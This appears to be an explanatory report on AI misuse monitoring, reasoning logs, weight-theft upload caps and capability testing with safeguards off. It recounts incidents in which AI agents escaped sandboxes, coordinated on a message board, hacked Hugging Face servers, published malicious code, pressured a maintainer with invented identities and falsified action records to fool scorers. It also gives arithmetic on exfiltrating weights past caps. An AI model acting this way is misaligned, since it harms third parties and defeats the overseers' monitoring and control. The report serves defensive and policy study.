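3. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it and keeps a log of access.
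4. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, for signs of stolen logins, and for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database.
5. If they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team collects it and investigates, using the full text in its own storage.

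A firm can adopt customer storage, customer keys or fully automated review without adopting the others. OpenAI's design is similar except in the last step, where the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI also learns the category and severity of the suspected misuse.

| | Zero retention | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Usually nobody | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
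| Who holds the keys | No stored text | Provider, unless the customer adds its own | Customer | Customer |
| Checks across requests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can read flagged text | Usually nobody | Approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| Who receives the flag | Provider, for single requests | Provider | Customer | Customer, with category and severity to OpenAI |

Both companies still call the result zero data retention, because the provider stores nothing it can read. But the text now exists for some time in the customer's storage. Under the older arrangement, the customer could choose to have no record anywhere. Separate storage is better than one store holding everybody's conversations, because a thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately. A court can still order the customer to hand over its logs.

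The customer's keys also don't hide the text from the provider's software, which has to read it to check it. Customers must trust that the software passes nothing on to a person, and that an update won't change this. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's claim that staff never read the conversations. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists trust boundaries, software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

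Anthropic's system entered public beta on 24 November, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Eligible organisations can use it directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Availability on Microsoft's cloud was still to come. In some of the cloud versions, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data stays on that company's systems. By early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed the new arrangement beside the old one, which it now calls "Legacy ZDR". Under the new arrangement, customers pay for the storage and cannot submit large batches of requests for later processing.

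OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September. By late November, its documentation offered Private Safety Processing to approved customers who set up their own storage. OpenAI could now impose the version in which it stores the encrypted text itself. After written notice, it may declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer and keep that customer's conversations in a form that its staff cannot read unless the law requires it.

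### When the customer is the misuser

Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the customer wants the misuse to stop. A bank will want to know if an employee is using Claude to plan a fraud, or if somebody has stolen a login. It can also tell more easily than Anthropic whether an odd series of requests came from a security test it had ordered. But the bank has to staff the work, as Help Net Security points out, and a busy security team may leave alerts unread.

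If the attackers run the account, they are the ones who receive the flag. At best nothing happens, and at worst they compare each Safety Case with the prompts in their own storage and work out what to avoid next time.

OpenAI can partly address this by acting on the category and severity it receives, for example by suspending the account. But that evidence is thin, because a security firm testing a client's network and a gang attacking the same network might both trigger a severe hacking alert. The customer can share the conversations to clear its name, but an honest firm bound by confidentiality might refuse, just as a guilty one would.

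OpenAI also has a measure called Safety Retention. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can end zero retention for a given customer on a given model, then keep the conversations its classifiers flag and have people read them. But it must tell the customer in writing first, which would give a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or move elsewhere. OpenAI would also still have no access to the conversations that raised the suspicion, so the measure is better at ending misuse than at finding out what happened.

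Anthropic's answer is less clear. In its September announcement, it says flags go straight to the customer but doesn't mention receiving a copy. Anthropic can still act on what its real-time classifiers catch, but these check requests as they arrive, and a split project is designed to get past them. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic admits. A quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important took part in the consultations, and firms like these are unlikely to be fronts for criminals.

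The group admitted is already growing, however, because Anthropic is working to support products that other companies build on Claude and sell to their own customers. Admission then depends partly on how well those companies know their users, and an identity check doesn't reveal what someone will do later. Anthropic could close some of the gap by collecting the same two pieces of information that OpenAI receives. It would learn a little about its customers' affairs but still see none of their conversations.

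Neither design clearly deals with an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. Anthropic itself argued that sophisticated misuse spreads across accounts. If an attacker splits a project between two firms, and each firm holds its own logs and investigates its own flags, no one may ever see both halves. The same is true of a project split between Claude on Amazon's cloud and Claude on Google's. The 30-day rule also had this second weakness, because the data stayed with each cloud provider, but it let Anthropic hold the logs of all the customers who dealt with it directly. Anthropic's reviewers could also learn from an attack on one customer what to look for at the next. Under the new system, they may have to learn only from what customers tell them.

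### The interim return to zero retention

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not ready on 1 September. Until it was, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later Fable 5.2, with zero retention. For these customers, Anthropic gave up the stored logs it had called essential a few weeks before. Twelve weeks passed before the public beta, though some customers may have switched earlier in the phased rollout.

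To limit the exposure, Anthropic restricted the offer to customers' internal business applications and excluded the Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards. It kept the real-time classifiers running and could withdraw the offer from anyone who misused it. Choosing customers carefully also lowers the chance that one of them is an attacker.

It does much less against stolen logins. A thief using a respectable bank's account benefits from the bank's reputation, and Anthropic had said that this kind of misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time, which it could not do for these customers during the interim. Some large firms monitor their own use of AI and may have noticed a thief themselves.

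Missing logs also prevent later searches. Anthropic was able to search for more cases like its July incidents because it had kept transcripts of its own work. If someone discovers a new kind of attack next year, nobody will be able to check whether it happened in these accounts in the autumn of 2026 unless the customer kept its own records. For the same reason, Anthropic may never know how much misuse it missed.

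Anthropic may have judged that a few months of weaker detection among selected customers was a small risk. It may also have worried about losing those customers to OpenAI, which had announced its own system 13 days earlier. It could instead have kept the 30-day rule until the new system worked. Regulated firms would then have had to stay on older Claude models for a few more months or go to a competitor.

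## Recorded model reasoning and limits on outgoing data

Developers don't need customers' permission to record their own models' work, and those records matter more as models do more of the research. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, working through the problem, trying approaches and stating what they plan to do next.

Reviewers want the recorded reasoning because an action alone can be ambiguous. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might delete a failing test from a program because the test was out of date or because deleting it was the quickest way to make the program appear to work. The reasoning before the edit may show which explanation is right. Models sometimes leave out things that influenced them, so the record is not a complete account, but reviewers can return to it later with new questions, as Anthropic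 did after its July incidents.

Anthropic plans to record much more than transcripts. The October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical AI development work. AI systems will search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Under its current policy, Anthropic will also look for training processes or data that conflict with its constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since an incident in July 2026.

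Anthropic's policy ties this plan to models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. The company thinks AI could automate research on that scale as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for a developer at about the same stage, so the fullest records and the tightest limits on outgoing data would take effect at about the same time.

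### The cap on outgoing data

The draft's hardware limit relies on model weights being far larger than the text that people need from a model. A connection can therefore be fast enough for the text but far too slow for the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the idea in 2024. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, guessed that there was a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply stop any theft that didn't involve physically entering the data centre, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

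The cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep those outputs small. A developer can run systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, send out totals instead of raw results, or send out a research plan for weaker models to carry out elsewhere. They also suggest "stripping thinking tokens from inference responses", but those tokens are the model's written reasoning, the record that reviewers want.

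Suppose that the weights take up 1 terabyte and that 100,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, at 2 bytes per token. Together they produce 10 megabytes a second. If the channel is just large enough for all of this, then:

theft time = size of weights ÷ channel speed = 1,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB/s = 100,000 seconds

The theft would take about 28 hours. If 95% of the tokens are reasoning and stay inside the system, the limit on outgoing data can drop to half a megabyte a second, and the same theft would take about 23 days.

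Both figures assume the thief takes over the whole channel, which would cut off the agents and probably alert someone. A thief who hid the data in a tenth of the traffic would need about 12 days with the larger channel and 230 days with the smaller one. Sending out the reasoning makes theft 20 times faster in both cases.

The reasoning would go only to the rest of the SL5 network, which has no outside connection either. A developer that trusted this outer network could set a looser cap. But the cap is meant for cases where the other defences fail, so relying on them to justify loosening it partly defeats its purpose.

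The reasoning could instead leave on encrypted physical media, like other large transfers. In the example, the agents write about 820 gigabytes of reasoning a day, which fits on one drive. Most of the weights would fit on it too, so someone would have to check the drive's contents inside the enclave before it left.

### What compression changes

Compression lets more text out under the same limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes compressing real chatbot conversations by having a small language model predict each token. Predictable text takes very few bits, and the recipient can restore the original exactly with a copy of the same model. With small models tuned to the topic, the text shrank to about a tenth of its size. The paper counts an uncompressed token as roughly 17 bits, or just over 2 bytes, so its result can be applied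 to the example.

Thieves can use compression as well. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief doesn't need to use stolen weights immediately, and can repair a heavily compressed copy later with extra training. They report compressing a small open model about 16-fold. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

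| What leaves the enclave | Channel | Time to steal 1 TB | Time if the thief compresses 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and reasoning | 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Answers only | 0.5 MB/s | 23 days | 35 hours |
| Answers and reasoning, compressed | 1 MB/s | 12 days | 17 hours |
| Answers only, compressed | 0.05 MB/s | 230 days | 14 days |

The last column is a pessimistic case. When Brown and colleagues compressed a larger model about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They argue that attackers could reach 100-fold, but the evidence for this is weaker and is mainly how closely the compressed weights of bigger models match the originals. Companies also often run models in a form that is already two to four times smaller, so a thief would gain less from compressing them further. Even a few-fold compression would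 still cut 23 days to about a week, which gives a developer worried about theft by states a strong reason to keep the channel as small as it can.

Even with compression, exporting reasoning along with answers makes theft 20 times faster than exporting answers alone, assuming both compress equally well. A developer might accept that and use the reduction in data volume to export the reasoning record, since theft would still take 12 days, about half as long as with uncompressed answers alone.

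Stronger compression loses the exact words. Asking the model for a short rewrite cut solutions to competition maths problems to 3–4% of their original size. That may be enough for someone who wants the solution, but a reviewer looking for a suspicious remark needs the original text.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much narrower channel, in which a weak model asks a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. The strong model's answers total ten bits, between 0.06% and 0.4% of a full reply. After revising, the weak model solved 23–72% of the problems on easier tests that it had failed and a stronger model could solve, and 7–38% of such problems on harder tests. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the strong model had the correct answer to refer to. On the easier tests, the weak model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

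They suggest letting the most capable models communicate only in this way, with a weaker model writing the text that users see. People outside would then have a full record of the weaker model's reasoning but only yeses and noes from the stronger one, which they have most reason to watch.

### Checking the text for hidden data

Another approach is to let the reasoning out but make it hard to hide anything in it. An attacker who controls a model's server could smuggle out the weights by encoding them in small changes to the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second, isolated server that runs the model again over the same text, with the same random seed, and checks whether each token is one the model would have produced. Because of small numerical differences between runs, the check must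 tolerate some variation, and an attacker can still hide a little data in it.

On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this room came to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The traffic in the example is close to a terabyte a day. The check should work on reasoning as well as answers, because the model produces both token by token. A developer could then let all the reasoning leave and still limit a thief who hid data in the text to roughly the pace in the table's last row.

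Anthropic has tried something similar. By October it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its live systems came from a particular set of weights. It also signs all its internal token traffic, and this has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault.

The check doesn't stop an attacker who bypasses the checking server and uses the connection directly. At the full 10 megabytes a second, that attacker needs 28 hours. This risk may be acceptable at SL4. SL5 calls for a limit that holds even when detection fails, so exporting all the raw reasoning conflicts with that requirement unless the developer can tolerate the larger channel. Otherwise, the review has to move somewhere that doesn't require exporting all the reasoning.

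### Review inside the enclave

Redwood Research proposed storing all of the reasoning in the data centre and sending out only what a monitoring AI flags. Storage isn't a problem, since a year of reasoning in the example takes up about 300 terabytes before compression. The agents write about 410 billion reasoning tokens a day, so AI would have to do nearly all the reading wherever the record was kept.

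Verdicts use very little bandwidth. Suppose the reviewing AI sends out a 100-byte verdict for every hour of each agent's work, and a 1,000-token excerpt for one hour in a hundred. Together, these come to about 3.3 kilobytes a second, less than 1% of the smaller channel.

People outside then have to trust the reviewer, because a verdict of "nothing found" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. In its recommendations for this tier, Anthropic warns that AI systems may be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. If the reviewer is a copy of the model under review, it may have the same fault. A weaker model is less likely to have that fault but may miss more.

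Random checks would help. The developer could export the full reasoning for one agent-hour in a thousand, which would use about 2% of the channel. Someone outside the enclave should choose the hours after they have ended, so that nothing inside can prepare for the check. The sample would still contain 17 million tokens for every hour of operation, so a different AI would have to read most of it, with people reading a small part.

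The record must also stay unaltered until someone asks for it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar arrangement for parties that don't trust each other. One party stores its evidence and hands over commitments, which are short cryptographic fingerprints that would expose a later change. The other party can then demand that a random part of the evidence be placed in a secure environment that releases only a disclosure in an agreed format. In the paper's example, a 32-byte fingerprint for every agent-hour would use less than a kilobyte a second.

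Reviewing inside the enclave conflicts with another part of the draft standard, which calls for keeping software inside enclaves to a minimum. Thiergart and colleagues place systems that don't need direct access to the weights, including less dangerous models, outside the enclave. By that rule a reviewer belongs outside, because it only reads text. But they also recommend moving systems into the enclave if they need a lot of data, and the reviewer does.

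Putting it inside would add a second model, a large database and search tools, each of which could contain a flaw. The reviewer would also read whatever the agents write, including text planted to mislead it. The ban on interactive coding would stop investigators from writing a new search whenever they find a lead. They could send questions from outside to an approved search tool, but each new kind of search would need testing and signing first.

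RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an even more minimal design, with purpose-built features, fixed software and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. Fixed software would be a poor fit for a reviewer, because a developer would want to update the reviewer whenever it missed something.

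One-way links might solve this problem, however. A developer could build a separate log room in the same facility and send it records from the weight enclave over a fast one-way link. The room would hold the reviewer and the records but no weights, and the strict cap would apply to its outgoing connection. If a thief smuggled weights into the room, the cap would still apply to any attempt to send them out. The enclave could keep its minimal software, and the developer could change the room's software more often. The room would need the same guards and searches as the enclave, because someone could otherwise carry a drive out. The draft does not provide for such a room and would have to count it as part of the enclave when setting the limit on outgoing data.

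Developers have little experience working on isolated networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows people down, though without matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

### The log store as a target

A central record of all critical development work would also contain most of a company's research methods. It would show which experiments worked, which failed, and often why the researchers or their models tried them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues estimate in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole the company's methods could skip years of work.

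The cap on outgoing data does not protect these methods. A 5,000-byte description of a new training technique would pass through the smaller channel in a hundredth of a second. Someone could also pass it on in conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human spying highly feasible for attackers at every level, so anyone who can read the whole store is an obvious person to recruit.

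Their main remedy is to divide information so that fewer systems hold it and fewer people know all of it, whereas a central store concentrates it. But if each project kept its own records, a saboteur could spread the work across several projects and nobody would see the pattern. An attack split between customers who hold their own logs may go unseen for the same reason.

The developer could store each project's records separately and let only the automated reviewer read across them. A human investigator would see the flagged passages and would need a second person's approval to open more. This limits what any one person learns, though some investigations will need someone with full access. It also gives the reviewer access to more information than any other system in the company, so its software and the list of people who can change that software need at least as much protection as the records.

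Anthropic has not said in its public roadmap who will be able to read its central records. The company withholds some security details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, and it could reasonably withhold a list of those readers. Outsiders would still benefit from knowing whether the investigators report to the research managers whose projects they examine.

### Hidden reasoning and training pressure

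Developers also often hide raw reasoning from users. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it gives a copycat model the steps as well as the result. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users only a summary and cited competitive advantage as one reason. The developer can still record the full text. Hiding it from customers may even help reviewers, because the company then has less reason to make the reasoning polite or presentable. But customers and outside testers with ordinary access must rely on a summary, which may omit important parts of the reasoning.

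Training can make the full record less informative too. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write better-looking reasoning while behaving much as before. In an experiment that OpenAI researchers published in March 2025, a model cheated on programming tasks, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning often no longer showed it.

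Later results were more reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, had not noticeably made reasoning harder to monitor at the scale then in use. They also found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

The finding about length creates a problem for a developer trying to save bandwidth. Redwood Research suggested training a strong model to write replies that compress well, which means shorter replies that are closer to what a weak model would have written. This may do little harm to answers, but if the reasoning also had to leave the enclave, the developer would be tempted to train it in the same way. That training would probably remove some of the unusual passages that reviewers look for. If the reasoning stays inside, the developer doesn't need to shorten it to save bandwidth.

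But training also happens inside the enclave, so the reviewer's verdicts would be close to the systems that score the model during training. If those systems received the verdicts, even by mistake, the model could learn to satisfy the reviewer, so a developer has to keep the verdicts and those systems separate. When the reviewer finds cheating, repairing the task that rewarded it is safer than training the model on the reasoning that revealed it.

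## Capability tests with safeguards switched off

Developers assign a model to a risk tier mainly by testing what it can do, but the safeguards in a finished product interfere with these tests. The model may refuse to write an attack program, or classifiers may block the request before it reaches the model. So testers usually switch some of the safeguards off when they measure dangerous abilities.

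In an invented example, a model can break into 60% of the targets in a hacking test, and its classifiers stop nine attempts out of ten. The model scores 6% with the classifiers on, and the developer might put it in too low a tier. A thief who copied the weights would run the model without classifiers and get the full 60%. A user with a reliable jailbreak might get nearly as much. A test with the safeguards on is still useful for judging a product, but the developer can't use it to decide how carefully to guard the weights.

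Testers differ in what they switch off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that left out the classifiers and monitoring found in its products but kept the models' safety training. OpenAI also left out its products' standing instructions to the model and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. Britain's AISI went further, according to its *Incident Report*, and gave models open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

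### Why the risk grows with capability

Anthropic started its hacking tests in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A model that struggles with such exercises is unlikely to do much harm if the test environment has a security hole, because it probably won't find the hole and won't get far if it does. Switching off its classifiers therefore adds almost no risk and gives a more accurate score.

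A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software may also find them in the software used to contain it. Hacking tests make this more likely because they reward persistence and approaches the testers didn't plan for. Testers also run these tests thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will probably occur. Because testing comes before release, the developer has to choose the containment before it knows how capable the model is.

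AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

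Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no direct internet connection, but all the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach and tried to get to the internet through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

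On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic overloaded the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it with tighter rules. The leaders of incident response still did not understand why the messages mattered, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

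Agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight on 8 July. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to a forensic analysis cited by The Decoder.

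Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. On 20 July investigators connected those agents to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

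According to OpenAI, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. The agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

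### Unsolved tasks, training and missing instructions

OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent that can't finish its task by the intended method has more reason to look for another. It also has more time to look. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, to measure their full ability.

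AISI's runs partly support this explanation. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Training also played a part. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing their surroundings, and that both became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. Anthropic tested the effect of such rewards by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was rewarded. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved as much before this training. A developer that fixes only its tests may therefore still be testing a model that has learned to misbehave in training.

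The agents that attacked Hugging Face had run without the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products, and without the review model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the product instructions and software could reduce the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold. The review model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

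The hundredfold drop suggests that testers had switched off more than they needed to. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin the score of a hacking test, but an instruction to stay within the exercise might not affect it, because a model that obeys can still attack its assigned target with its full capability. A developer can check this by running the solvable tasks with and without the instruction. If the scores match, the developer gains nothing by leaving the instruction out.

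However, agents can disregard an instruction. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. The agents reasoned that joining would help the others, and a sentence in the prompt may do little to counter the influence of several hundred peers.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases. In the four it found, the models already had internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the public registry removed it.

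In July Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup and the false statement in its prompts that there was no internet access. In September it partly retracted this, because the models had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs of a real target, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

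AISI's incident, from the same month, better shows how often such behaviour can occur with open access. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. Agents acted out of bounds in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and in 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

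| Tester | Internet access in the test | How the tester found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents broke out | Alert about later attacks on its own systems | 8 days after the intrusion began |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Searches of old transcripts | About 7 months in the oldest case |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Alert about unusual outgoing traffic | Up to 3 days |

The delays are as worrying as the access. All three organisations could have monitored the tests live, but none monitored them well enough to stop the first harmful action.

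Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) added some milder cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It had also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

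Anthropic nevertheless responded more broadly by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut would last until Anthropic could guarantee control of its agents.

### What offline tests miss

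The suspension should have little effect on many hacking tests. Most of the ones that Anthropic describes were supposed to be offline, and a tester who wants to know whether a model can find a flaw in a given program can put the program and its documentation in the sandbox.

Working offline is a bigger drawback in tests of longer attacks. A human attacker looks up how unfamiliar software works, downloads tools and searches for leaked employee passwords. A model that can't do these things may fail at a step that a stolen copy with internet access would manage easily. The test would then understate the danger, which is what testers were trying to avoid by switching off the classifiers. Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare. A new model might seem no better than the last one only because it was tested offline, so Anthropic would have to retest some older models offline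 too.

Offline tests also reveal less about how a model behaves. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. It is hard to determine which from an offline test.

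A stored copy of the web would restore some of the realism. Agents could read documentation and download tools from it, and nothing they did would reach a real person. OpenAI now allows its riskiest work no internet access beyond a caching service. But the caching service it had in May passed requests on to live websites, which a fixed copy would not do, and agents used it to create a repository and run a program on Hugging Face. A fixed copy also goes out of date and can't respond to a login attempt or an email, so a model that needs a reply from another system would still be stuck.

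AISI plans to keep some internet access in its hacking tests but control each connection more finely, and testers will have to justify the access each time. This keeps the tests more realistic than Anthropic's suspension does, but it relies more on getting the controls right.

### Stronger isolation

One response to these incidents is to keep testing without safeguards but build better sandboxes, and much of OpenAI's plan does this. OpenAI now requires risky code written by models to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also isolating or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach, and using its own models to look for weaknesses. On this view, the cumulative assumption still holds, because the developer keeps the old test and adds protection around it.

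There is good evidence that isolating test environments helps prevent incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. It also searched transcripts of recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox system and found that models had used several configuration mistakes, but it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

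OpenAI's experience is less encouraging, since its agents escaped their sandbox again about two days after the rebuild. But that sandbox had ordinary weaknesses. Many agents had shared one set of credentials and one service, and staff had let tests continue after an alert. The incident shows that a capable model will find such weaknesses quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how well-built isolation would hold up.

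Good isolation also has to protect the developer's own systems. The agents that set off the alert on 19 July had gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. Cutting the company's research network off from the internet would have kept them away from Hugging Face but not from that cluster. The sandbox also can't be fully sealed, because the agent gets its instructions from the model, which runs elsewhere. Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow one connection, to the model's interface, and keep the access keys out of the sandbox.

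In the draft SL5 design, hacking tests would need to run outside the weight enclave, with only prompts and replies passing between the test environment and the enclave. Otherwise, an agent that broke out of its sandbox would already be inside the enclave with the weights.

### A different test design

Isolation limits the damage when a model tries to escape the test environment. A developer can also design tests that give the model less reason to try and that stop it sooner if it does.

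The easiest change is to remove impossible tasks. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every task has a solution before they run it. This is simple for exercises built around a known flaw, since a person or an earlier model can demonstrate the solution. It is harder for the most difficult tasks. ExploitGym reports that some of its tasks may be impossible, but others among the 198 may only be very hard, and solving those would show that a new model had reached a stricter tier. If a developer dropped every task that no model had solved, it would lose these too. It would be better to keep the tasks with a demonstrated solution and run the doubtful ones separately under closer watch.

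Anthropic also tells testers to state the limits of the exercise as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still makes sense if the setup fails and the model can reach the internet, but a false statement of fact gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Monitoring is the larger change. A product's classifier checks whether an action is dangerous, and almost every action in a hacking test is. A monitor can instead check whether the action stays within the exercise. It doesn't have to block the model's attacks on its assigned target, so it doesn't lower the model's score.

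Monitoring alone isn't enough at the boundary. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 300 actions in that hour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, so an hour would have been fast enough in that case. It would be too slow for an agent whose first action is harmful, such as publishing malicious code.

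If a model tries to escape the sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access, Anthropic's monitor stops the action, ends the run and alerts a person. This has a small, measurable effect on the score. If the monitor ends 4% of runs and testers count them as failures, the model's true success rate can be at most 4 percentage points above the measured rate. The gap can be much larger with a product classifier that stops most attempts.

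Testers who need to know whether a model can escape its sandbox can measure that separately. Anthropic recommends telling the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. It recommends running this test under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Monitors can also be fooled. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. At OpenAI, agents tried to falsify records of their actions so that the scorer would pass them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors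 ultimately receive. Either way, a monitor should also get a network traffic log recorded outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it.

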